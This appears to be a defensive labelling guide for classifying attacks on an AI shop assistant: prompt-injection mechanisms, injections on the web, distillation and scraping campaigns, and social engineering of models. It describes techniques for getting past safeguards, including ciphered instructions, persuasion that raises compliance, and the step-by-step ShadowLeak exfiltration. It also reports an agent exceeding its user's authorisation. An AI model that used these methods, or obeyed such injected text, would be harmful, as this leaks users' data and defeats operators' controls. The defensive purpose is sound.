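Knowing how attackers build injections makes unfamiliar ones easier to spot. Damianakis and Psounis describe six decisions a model makes about a piece of text: how to read it, which source to attribute it to, how to rank it against other instructions, how to weigh the reasons for complying, how to judge the request within a situation, and what form the response should take. This account simplifies how models behave and doesn't describe their internal workings. An attacker can interfere with any of the six decisions without changing the request itself.

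In the table's examples below, a reviewer wants the camping assistant to recommend a particular tent. For each mechanism, the table gives the percentage of attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis found to use it, first in public benchmarks and then in the LLMail-Inject competition.

| What the attacker works on | What the reviewer might do | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Tell the assistant outright to recommend the tent, whatever the customer wants | 99% | 99% |
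| The apparent source | Format the line to look like a message from the shop's own software | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility to inspection | Write the line in a simple cipher, so that a filter misses it but the model can still read it | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | Explain that the shop's manager has approved the change | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | Ask the assistant to play a character in a story who adores this tent | 14% | 4% |
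| The form of the response | Require the reply to begin with the tent's name and forbid any follow-up questions | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because attackers combine mechanisms. The median benchmark template uses two. Competitors in LLMail-Inject, who could see defences stopping their attempts, relied on faking the source and hiding the text far more than the benchmark designers did. This is only one competition, but it suggests that labellers who practise on benchmark examples will get used to attacks that are too easy to read.

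Some of the mechanisms are easy to confuse, and Damianakis and Psounis give rules for telling them apart. An attacker who claims authority in ordinary prose gives the model a reason to comply, but putting the claim in a fake system message changes its apparent source. Claiming to be a manager also gives a reason, while telling the model to act as a manager changes the situation. Arguing against refusal gives a reason, and forbidding it restricts the form of the response. Invisible characters that reach the model affect legibility, but an HTML comment, which browsers hide from people, counts as delivery.

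A labeller should decode any disguised text first, because the other tests require reading it. They should check for the instruction itself last, since every injection contains one.

None of the six mechanisms is proof of an attack. A customer can restrict the form of the response by asking for a table, or change the situation by asking the assistant to talk like a pirate. The answers to the three questions determine whether the text is an injection, and the mechanism belongs in the technique field of the record.

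### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had already put on the web, whereas benchmarks and competitions contain attacks written for researchers. They searched pages from 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection. The search included the headers that servers send with the pages. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 31,206, and confirmed 15,387 of them.

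Injections are rare by this count. Confirmed ones appeared on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight in every million. The true number is higher, because a keyword search misses disguised wording, most other languages, text in images and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. The number may also have grown, since Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

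Most injections use copied wording. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. About 99% of the injections were meant to replace the model's task outright. That figure is partly a result of the method, since many of the search phrases were ways of telling a model to ignore its instructions.

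The objectives were more varied. One injection could have several, so these counts overlap:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce garbage.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that read a form to include a certain word in its answer.
- 2,632 told the model to drop its instructions for no clear purpose.
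- 1,521 promoted something, such as a product, a source or a job candidate.
- 13 tried to steal data, such as a system prompt or keys.

The figure for theft is weak evidence about private mailboxes and company documents, where an attacker would have more to steal, because Common Crawl collects public pages and largely misses anything behind a login.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 different injections and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, asking for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its owner had hidden a line from human readers, so the line looks like ordinary content.

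These low rates don't show that the models were good at resisting injections. Given full HTML, the models failed to produce a usable answer in about a fifth of the runs, because the pages were too long for some of them, and a model that fails in this way can't follow an injection. The models also had no tools and only one simple task, so the results may not apply to an agent that can send mail. They may not apply to newer models either.

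The model's replies can mislead a labeller. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. A warning in the reply is good evidence of an injection, but it doesn't show that the attack failed.

### Text that only discusses injection

Khodayari and colleagues rejected 15,819 of their matches, just over half. Nearly all of these came from Common Crawl, where 57% of the matches were not injections. The phrases appeared in tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The easiest mistake to make with this label is to apply it to a quotation because the phrase is familiar.

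Khodayari and colleagues looked at 1,000 characters of text around each match and at its position on the page. They grouped similar cases, inspected samples by hand and opened representative pages in a browser. For the remaining cases, they asked whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated model or agent, or only described, quoted or explained such an instruction.

They accepted every match in a server's headers as genuine without this scrutiny, and those matches make up about half of the confirmed injections. This seems reasonable because people don't publish tutorials in headers, and the most common header was called "X-AI". It would be a bad rule for chat logs, where people paste all kinds of text.

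The same test works for the camping shop. Suppose a customer pastes in a news story about a hijacked shopping assistant and asks whether it could happen here. The story quotes the attacker's text, but the journalist is explaining it to readers and the customer wants an answer, so this is not injection. It still isn't injection if the assistant gets confused and obeys the quotation, though the shop would then have a fault to fix.

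The kind of page helps to identify an injection but isn't conclusive. An attacker could hide a live instruction in a page that looks like a security tutorial, and a labeller who assumed every tutorial was harmless would miss it. Text hidden from human readers deserves a closer look, since a tutorial has no reason to conceal its examples. About 87% of the confirmed injections were not visible to a person using a browser.

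Searching for phrases can also miss real attacks. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, could extract an organisation's private data just by emailing one of its employees. Damianakis and Psounis describe how the attacker addressed the instructions to the employee instead of the assistant and phrased them as routine steps, to get past a classifier. A labeller who relied on phrases would have seen an ordinary office email. A labeller who asked the third question would be more likely to catch the attack, because following the steps would have sent company data to an outsider.

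### When a site owner protects content

Prompt injections on the public web usually come from the site's own operator rather than a stranger. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78% of confirmed injections to the operator, 20% to material that others had placed on the site, such as job adverts, and only 1.4% to comments and other user contributions. Many of the operators wanted to keep AI systems away from their content.

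Suppose a hiking blogger adds a line to her blog saying that her photographs are copyrighted and that nobody may train a model on them. This is not a prompt injection, because it doesn't try to take control of the model. It states her terms and leaves the people who run the agent to decide what to do about them.

She could instead hide a line that tells any AI reader to abandon its task and print nonsense. If the camping assistant fetches her page to answer a customer's question about a trail, the line contradicts the customer's request and serves the blogger. Like the tent maker's review, it passes all three questions and should be labelled prompt injection.

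Whether the blogger's hidden line is also an attack depends on what "attack" implies. Khodayari and colleagues call such notes defensive and say their results don't show that either side is at fault. The blogger has a fair complaint if crawlers ignore her wishes, but her hidden line affects a customer's assistant reading one page as much as a company copying the whole site. Over half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found set no clear rule about access and were simply meant to spoil the output.

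The label should describe what the text does to the model, and the goal field can record that the author was protecting content. Notes meant to protect data made up more than a quarter of the confirmed injections, so a manager who read every confirmed injection as attempted fraud would badly misjudge the threat. Recording the goal separately also helps in choosing a response. The camping shop should stop its assistant from obeying the blogger's line, but it has no reason to report her for abuse and might decide to leave her site alone.

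If the shop hides a similar line in its own product pages to deter a rival's crawlers, its own assistant may read the line and start printing nonsense. The text belongs to the operator, so the answer to the first question rules out an injection against the shop. The line is still an injection against the rival's crawler. Whether that crawler was scraping is a separate matter that depends on how much it collected and on the shop's terms.

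## Recognising scraping

Whether a client is scraping depends on how much it collects and what the operator allows, and a single message rarely shows either. OWASP's list of automated threats to web applications describes scraping as collecting an application's content or other data for use elsewhere. That description is a good starting point for a language-model interface if the labeller adds the scheme's two conditions, that the collection is systematic and that it breaks the operator's terms. A customer who copies three tent descriptions into an email to a friend is using the content elsewhere but isn't scraping.

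The label "scraping" covers only data that someone takes out through the assistant. News stories often use the word for the reverse, when AI companies gather text from other people's websites. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions a case of this kind against Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, over content from Reddit. The label also excludes criminals who scrape other sites with a model's help. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes extortionists who appear to have scraped security researchers' bug reports while looking for victims, using Claude at most as a tool.

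### What people take in bulk

The first target of scraping is the model's ordinary answers, which another developer can use for distillation. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined distillation in testimony to a US Senate committee without suggesting any wrongdoing. The requests tend to look like competent, slightly stiff work instructions, which many honest customers also write. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an example that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning.

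Some distillation requests are more distinctive because they seek the reasoning a model does before it answers. A student model trained on that reasoning learns the method as well as the result. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract reasoning from its Gemini model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

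The second target is the documents an assistant fetches to answer questions, since its answers can reveal them. Scrapers either ask the model to repeat the fetched text word for word or work through the collection topic by topic. Qi and colleagues measured the first method in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), using custom chatbots built on OpenAI's platform. With 100 queries they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (roughly 32,000 words), but only 3% of a collection of about 1.57 million words (roughly 47,000 words). A large collection therefore takes many more queries to copy, which gives the operator more to notice.

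People can also extract text that a model memorised in training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat a single word until it began to output memorised passages (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They collected over 10,000 of these for about $200. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and then kept asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced over 70% of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. This kind of scraping can be visible in one session, because few people have an innocent reason to ask a model to continue a text several hundred times.

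Scraping of system prompts is the hardest kind for a single operator to recognise. Vassilev and colleagues found that a small set of fixed queries extracted most of the prompts they cover, so a collector can send the same few questions to hundreds of products. The camping shop would see one or two of those messages, and only a company that hosts assistants for many operators could see the whole collection effort. If the messages tell the assistant to reveal instructions that it is supposed to keep private, the shop should label them as direct prompt injection, since that much is visible in the text.

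### Sixteen million exchanges, 670 at a time

Anthropic's February report shows how little a single account can reveal. Anthropic attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of tools
- Moonshot AI: over 3.4 million, aimed at reasoning, tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision
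- DeepSeek: over 150,000, aimed at reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. The report doesn't give the length of the campaigns, so the daily rate is unknown. But a busy office worker could reach 670 in a few months, so that total alone wouldn't make an analyst suspect an individual account.

Later disclosures include dates. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a campaign it attributed to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In the letter, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The table shows daily rates calculated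 from that letter and the September report.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

These are rough averages, and the last row assumes that the relayed requests went through all 5,380 accounts. Still, three of the four rates are unremarkable. A programmer using a coding agent can easily exceed 26 exchanges in a morning, since each iteration of the agent's loop may count as one. At the peak rate of 860 a day, however, an account sends a request about every 100 seconds, day and night, and an analyst could reasonably flag it without looking at other accounts.

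An overall average can also obscure unusually active accounts. Anthropic says in its February report that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than a thousand, those accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

The September report puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges from May to July. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Anyone compiling campaign statistics from public disclosures should record the dates along with the totals.

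### Joining the accounts

An analyst can start with volume, but needs evidence that accounts are connected before adding up their traffic. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts were connected by identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the load across them. To trace the three campaigns to their developers, it also used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

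The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and single accounts with the throughput of a large business. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more signs from the same advisory, including similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

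Repetition is strong evidence of distillation. In Anthropic's description, the data analyst prompt looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic's other two hallmarks are heavy volume in a few areas and content that would be especially useful for training.

Someone who is copying documents has the opposite habit, because asking for the same document twice is a waste. The useful measure here is coverage, the share of the collection that a group of accounts has seen. Suppose the camping shop sells 10,000 products and forty accounts ask 250 questions each, making 10,000 questions in all. If each question were about a product picked at random, the chance that nobody asked about a given product would be

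(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the accounts would cover about 63% of the catalogue. Real customers would cover less, because they mostly ask about the popular tents. If the forty accounts have covered 98% with hardly any repeats, they are almost certainly dividing the catalogue between them. The shop can run this calculation without knowing who owns the accounts, though it has to log which product pages the assistant fetched for each question.

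Timing can show that accounts are connected even when the wording of their requests doesn't, because unrelated customers don't usually change their behaviour at the same time. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours nearly half the campaign's traffic had moved to it. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, the traffic quickly shifted to the second.

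Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. A company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card, a university may put thousands of students behind one network address, and a hospital may run a batch of requests at the same time every night. Two or three independent signs are much more convincing than one, especially if they include a sign from the content of the requests.

Accounts that share payment and network details can also belong to different people. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so developers there go through proxy services that resell access. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests. In the September report, some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Grouping accounts by payment details may therefore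 identify the reseller rather than the scraper. An analyst should then split the group by content before counting campaigns, to avoid counting three customers of one reseller as a single very large campaign.

### Scraping with other people's questions

A scraper can use other people's questions instead of writing its own. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi allegedly replayed saved conversations from its own models to collect Claude's answers. The questions came from real people with ordinary purposes, so they would have been as varied as normal traffic. Some contained names, email addresses and company data.

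Analysts can still look at what surrounds the question. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same fixed prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek used thinking signatures, the references Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning. They saved a signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. A signature in a session where it doesn't belong is one of the few signs of distillation that a single request can contain.

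These cases also show why it is safer to label the campaign as scraping and record each message only as part of it. A labeller who marks every relayed message as an attack will record thousands of people as attackers when they thought they were using a different product. A message with no known connection to a campaign and nothing hostile in its text should get no attack label.

A scraping campaign may not start with repetitive requests. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. An analyst looking only for repeated templates would have missed the test, although the requests plainly shared a purpose. Such requests may also deserve a second label, because many try to get around the model's rules.

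Some collection leaves no trace that the operator could find. According to the same report, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from other companies' apps, which had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Claude's logs would show those users and apps, but not SenseTime.

### How far to trust the disclosures

Most public information about these campaigns comes from the companies that say they were the victims. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but neither of its reports includes the logs, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and used the February report to argue for export controls on AI chips.

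OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to the Taipei Times (2026), it told a US House committee in a February memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions, and suggested that its attempts to block distillation had not ended the problem. The September advisory, issued by NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). At least some of its dates or model names must be wrong, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both US models came out after mid-2025, when R1 was already public. SecureWorld points out that the advisory also presents no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

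Alibaba had not responded to requests for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It did not immediately respond in September either, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the US announcements, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and saying that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

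The ministry argues mostly about whether distillation is wrong and says little about fake accounts or the number of requests. Many people outside China were also unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that people online were sceptical, partly because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded to train its models.

A labeller doesn't have to settle that dispute. Labelling a campaign as scraping doesn't imply that the collection was illegal or unfair, or that the operator obtained its own data properly. The name of the company behind the campaign belongs in a separate field, with a note of how certain the attribution is, because an analyst can be sure that forty accounts are copying a catalogue without knowing who runs them.

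The problem has continued since these disclosures. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers had turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. So when an operator sees scraping fall, the scrapers may have moved to another company's model, which is a reason for companies to share what they find.

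### Activity that looks like scraping

Heavy use is the most common case that looks like scraping but isn't. A translation agency might send a model 50,000 product descriptions a month, all with the same instructions. This has the volume, repetition and narrow focus of distillation, but the agency has one account in its own name, pays for what it uses and delivers the translations to its clients. A labeller should check the terms before going further, since many operators sell access for this kind of work.

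Researchers who evaluate models produce traffic that looks even more suspicious. They send thousands of questions in a fixed format, often on one subject, and save every answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions, so running it eleven times would produce roughly as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Volume alone could not have distinguished that evaluation from scraping. An investigator can also check whether the questions match a published test, whether the traffic stops when the test is finished and whether the researchers will explain what they are doing. None of these checks is conclusive, because a developer can run a benchmark and train on the answers afterwards.

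An advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld explains that the operator would do this without telling the account holder. The advisory says that safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about such changes, but the operator can only tell those it has recognised. A researcher mistaken for a scraper could publish test results based on responses that the operator had deliberately made worse.

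Distillation with permission is not scraping either. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some release models under licences that let anyone train on the outputs. The traffic may be identical to that of an illicit campaign, so the labeller has to find out what the licence allows. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation, which is narrower than the scraping label. A small company that openly trains on Claude's answers from one account, against the terms, would fall outside that definition but would still be scraping under the five-label scheme.

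Automated requests may also come from someone who has no interest in the answers. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes traffic to a honeypot, a decoy server that records what attackers do. The server received many requests for different models, all asking the question in the paper's title. Stevens concludes that the senders were looking for models left open on the internet, mainly to use them for free. A labeller could mistake the repetition for scraping, but the senders learned only that a model was there. This is reconnaissance, which none of the four named labels covers.

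If the senders find an open model, they may use it heavily at the owner's expense. This is theft of computing time, as is running up a bill on a stolen key, though stealing the key itself counts as credential fishing. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and work on a website that sold stolen card details. The attacker wanted a free assistant, and there is no sign that they tried to collect its outputs as data. But proxy services also use stolen keys for distillation traffic, so a stolen key doesn't rule out scraping, and the analyst still has to check what the requests were collecting.

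## Recognising social engineering

A labeller who suspects social engineering should first ask whom the attacker is trying to deceive, and record the answer in the target field. Some attackers try to persuade the model, like the visitor who tells the camping assistant that she is the regional manager and needs the staff discount. Others use the assistant to deceive its user, for example by planting text that makes it show customers a fake warning about their accounts. The labeller should look for evidence in what the model reads if the target is the model, or in what it writes if the target is the user.

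### Signs of persuasion

Both forms borrow from ordinary confidence tricks, so the same signs turn up in each.

| Sign | Aimed at the camping assistant | Aimed at a customer through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | A visitor says head office has approved her discount | A reply includes a notice that seems to come from the shop's security team |
| Urgency | She says the approval runs out in ten minutes | The notice gives the customer five minutes to confirm an order |
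| Invented prior agreement | She says the assistant promised her free delivery yesterday | The notice thanks the customer for joining a paid club and offers a link to cancel |
| Reciprocity | She mentions the glowing review she has just written and asks for a favour in return | The notice announces a free gift and asks the customer to fill in a form |
| Gradual escalation | She asks which tents are on offer, then how big the discounts are, then what the shop paid for the tents | The replies ask for a shoe size, then a postcode, then a date of birth |

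Precise details that nobody in the conversation can verify are a better sign of social engineering than an official tone, which plenty of honest people also use. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), which covers fraud against coding agents, describes a web page that cited a numbered article of some settlement rules, gave a reference number and set a 16:00 deadline that the agent had no way to check.

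No single sign is enough to identify social engineering. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, does not count ordinary politeness, plain factual argument or accurate citation of rules as persuasion. It classifies threats as coercion rather than persuasion. The five-label scheme doesn't need this distinction because its definition of social engineering covers both pressure and deception.

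*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) sets a stricter test. The sender must have an adversarial purpose, mislead the agent about something that matters to the task, and be trying to exploit the agent's response to a cue such as authority or obligation. If the evidence doesn't establish the purpose, Boots records the case as indeterminate.

A sender can meet this test while telling the truth about who they are. In one of Boots's examples, a research service identifies itself correctly, then claims that its registration entitles it to approve a publication. The camping shop's visitor may be the regional manager and still have no power to approve discounts. The labeller therefore has to check who is speaking, what evidence supports the claim, and whether that person can authorise the action.

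Gradual escalation is the hardest sign to see because each message can look innocent on its own, so the labeller needs the whole session. Curious customers also ask one question after another, but a visitor who uses one answer to argue for the next is more suspicious. For example, the visitor might argue that the assistant has already discussed discounts, so it may as well reveal the wholesale prices.

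### Experiments on persuading models

Researchers have tested for several years whether appeals to authority or urgency affect language models. It isn't obvious that they should, since a model has no boss or deadlines. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) traces this research back to work such as a 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues, who reworded requests using forty persuasion techniques and got more attacks past the models of the time.

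*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control. In the authority test, for example, the user said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, while in the control the promise came from a man with no knowledge of AI. Across all the tests, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

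The follow-up, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked about six regulated substances and ran each combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

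Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives compliance without and with each principle. The 2025 figures are for the insult only.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | 2025, insult | 2026, substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's name | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A smaller request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
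| Reciprocity | A bigger favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The overall gain fell from about 39 percentage points to 16. Some of the fall may be due to better resistance in the newer models, whose reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them. But the 2025 study also included an easier request, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. In 2026, all 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

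Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. In 2026, between 19% and 57% of the control prompts succeeded without persuasion, so a labeller who sees a model comply with a persuasive message can't assume that the persuasion was the reason.

The experiments also include prompts that the social engineering label doesn't cover. In the commitment test from 2025, the user asked the model to call them a bozo and then a jerk. The model complied every time, although the user told no lies and applied no pressure. In the 2026 authority prompt, the user asked the model to imagine being a chemistry student approached by Marie Curie, which is closer to role play than to a false claim about the real world. The studies are good evidence that social cues change what models do, but a labeller still has to find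 the deception or pressure in the particular case.

Boots tested an appeal to an earlier agreement more directly. An agent agreed to help with a limited task, and another agent later asked it to do something its user hadn't authorised. In one of two otherwise identical versions, the second agent also argued that the first should follow through on its agreement. That argument raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. The model, Qwen3-4B, is very small and often exceeded what its user had authorised even without the argument, so these rates are weak evidence of how a large commercial assistant would behave.

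Persuasion can also make a model less likely to comply. Jordan tried the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The smaller request was for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which member of a group deserved a particular criticism. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. When Jordan used requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, the technique didn't make any model significantly more compliant.

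Haggling customers also ask for less after a refusal. If a visitor asks the camping assistant for 50% off, is refused and then asks for 10%, the social engineering label doesn't apply unless she lies or applies pressure.

### Injections that read like office email

OpenAI's March 2026 post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* develops the company's comparison of prompt injection with social engineering. Early attackers could add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed it. As models learned to resist plain commands, attackers began to add plausible stories, and OpenAI says the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

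Its example is an email about a company restructuring. The sender follows up on documents that the recipient supposedly flagged at a meeting the previous Thursday and lists some routine tasks, one of which is to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox. The sender then says the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to submit these details to a compliance system, which is really the attacker's server. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process.

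OpenAI argues that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email contains no strange characters and no demand to ignore earlier instructions. Judging whether it is honest requires knowing whether the meeting took place and who owns the server.

OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits how much each worker can refund. Similarly, before ChatGPT sends information to a third party, it may show the user that information and ask for confirmation, or it may block the transfer.

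Unlike filters, labellers work after the event and can look things up. Someone labelling the restructuring email could check the recipient's calendar for the Thursday meeting and ask the personnel department whether the compliance system exists. The comparison with lie detection is a good reason not to label such an email from its text alone, but a labeller who makes these checks may still be able to classify it.

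The evidence that persuasion made this attack work is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The security company Radware discovered the flaw, which OpenAI fixed in 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple instruction with a plain web address worked about half the time. The success rate rose considerably when the researchers added urgency and made the address look like part of a compliance check. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much the urgency contributed.

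Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a longer technical account under the same name, describes the attempts in order. The agent refused a direct request to send the data out, and refused again when the researchers presented the request as the user's own wish. They made progress by telling the agent to use a particular browsing tool and to keep trying if the connection failed. The agent was still reluctant to put personal details in a web address, so they had it encode the details first, supposedly for security. That version worked every time in repeated tests.

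According to Radware, convincing the model that the task was legitimate was relatively easy, and the hard part was getting the agent to carry out a suspicious action. The excuse for the encoding was a deception, but the encoding also hid the data from a later check. A labeller can reasonably call the email both prompt injection and social engineering without deciding which part contributed most to the attack.

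Broader evidence on OpenAI's claim is mixed. The competitors in LLMail-Inject, who faced working defences, used persuasion far more often than benchmark designers did, which is consistent with the claim. But Damianakis and Psounis found persuasion in only two of the thirteen disclosed incidents they examined. That sample is too small to rule out a trend, and OpenAI sees many attacks that never become public.

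### The objection to comparing models with people

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which the company made in an earlier post about its Atlas browser. The Decoder argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to spot scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models, so the comparison risks shifting responsibility onto users.

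The point about responsibility is a weaker objection to the March post, which mostly recommends that developers restrict what an agent can do. Human and technical weaknesses also overlap more than The Decoder suggests, since experiments by Meincke and colleagues show that models respond to some of the same cues as people. The Decoder is right, though, that an attacker often doesn't need a story. The tent maker who plants a bare command in a review relies on the assistant's failure to separate instructions from data. Calling that social engineering would make the label nearly useless, because it would apply to every injection.

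### When a separate class is worth having

Damianakis and Psounis treat persuasion as one of six mechanisms within prompt injection. A shop could do the same by dropping the social engineering label and recording persuasion in the technique field. Whether it should depends on whether the label covers anything that "prompt injection" misses.

Damianakis and Psounis would add a class to their taxonomy only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, cannot be expressed as a technique within an existing class, recurs in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and needs a different defence. They wrote these conditions for classifying injected text, but the conditions are also useful for a broader set of labels.

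Suppose the camping shop's assistant can send a replacement when a parcel goes missing. A customer whose tent has arrived says that it hasn't, and the assistant sends another. This is social engineering rather than prompt injection, because the assistant still followed the shop's instructions but acted on a lie. Isolating untrusted text wouldn't help, since the shop wants the assistant to act on what customers tell it. The remedy is to check the delivery record. OpenAI mentions a similar case, in which a customer claims that a refund never went through.

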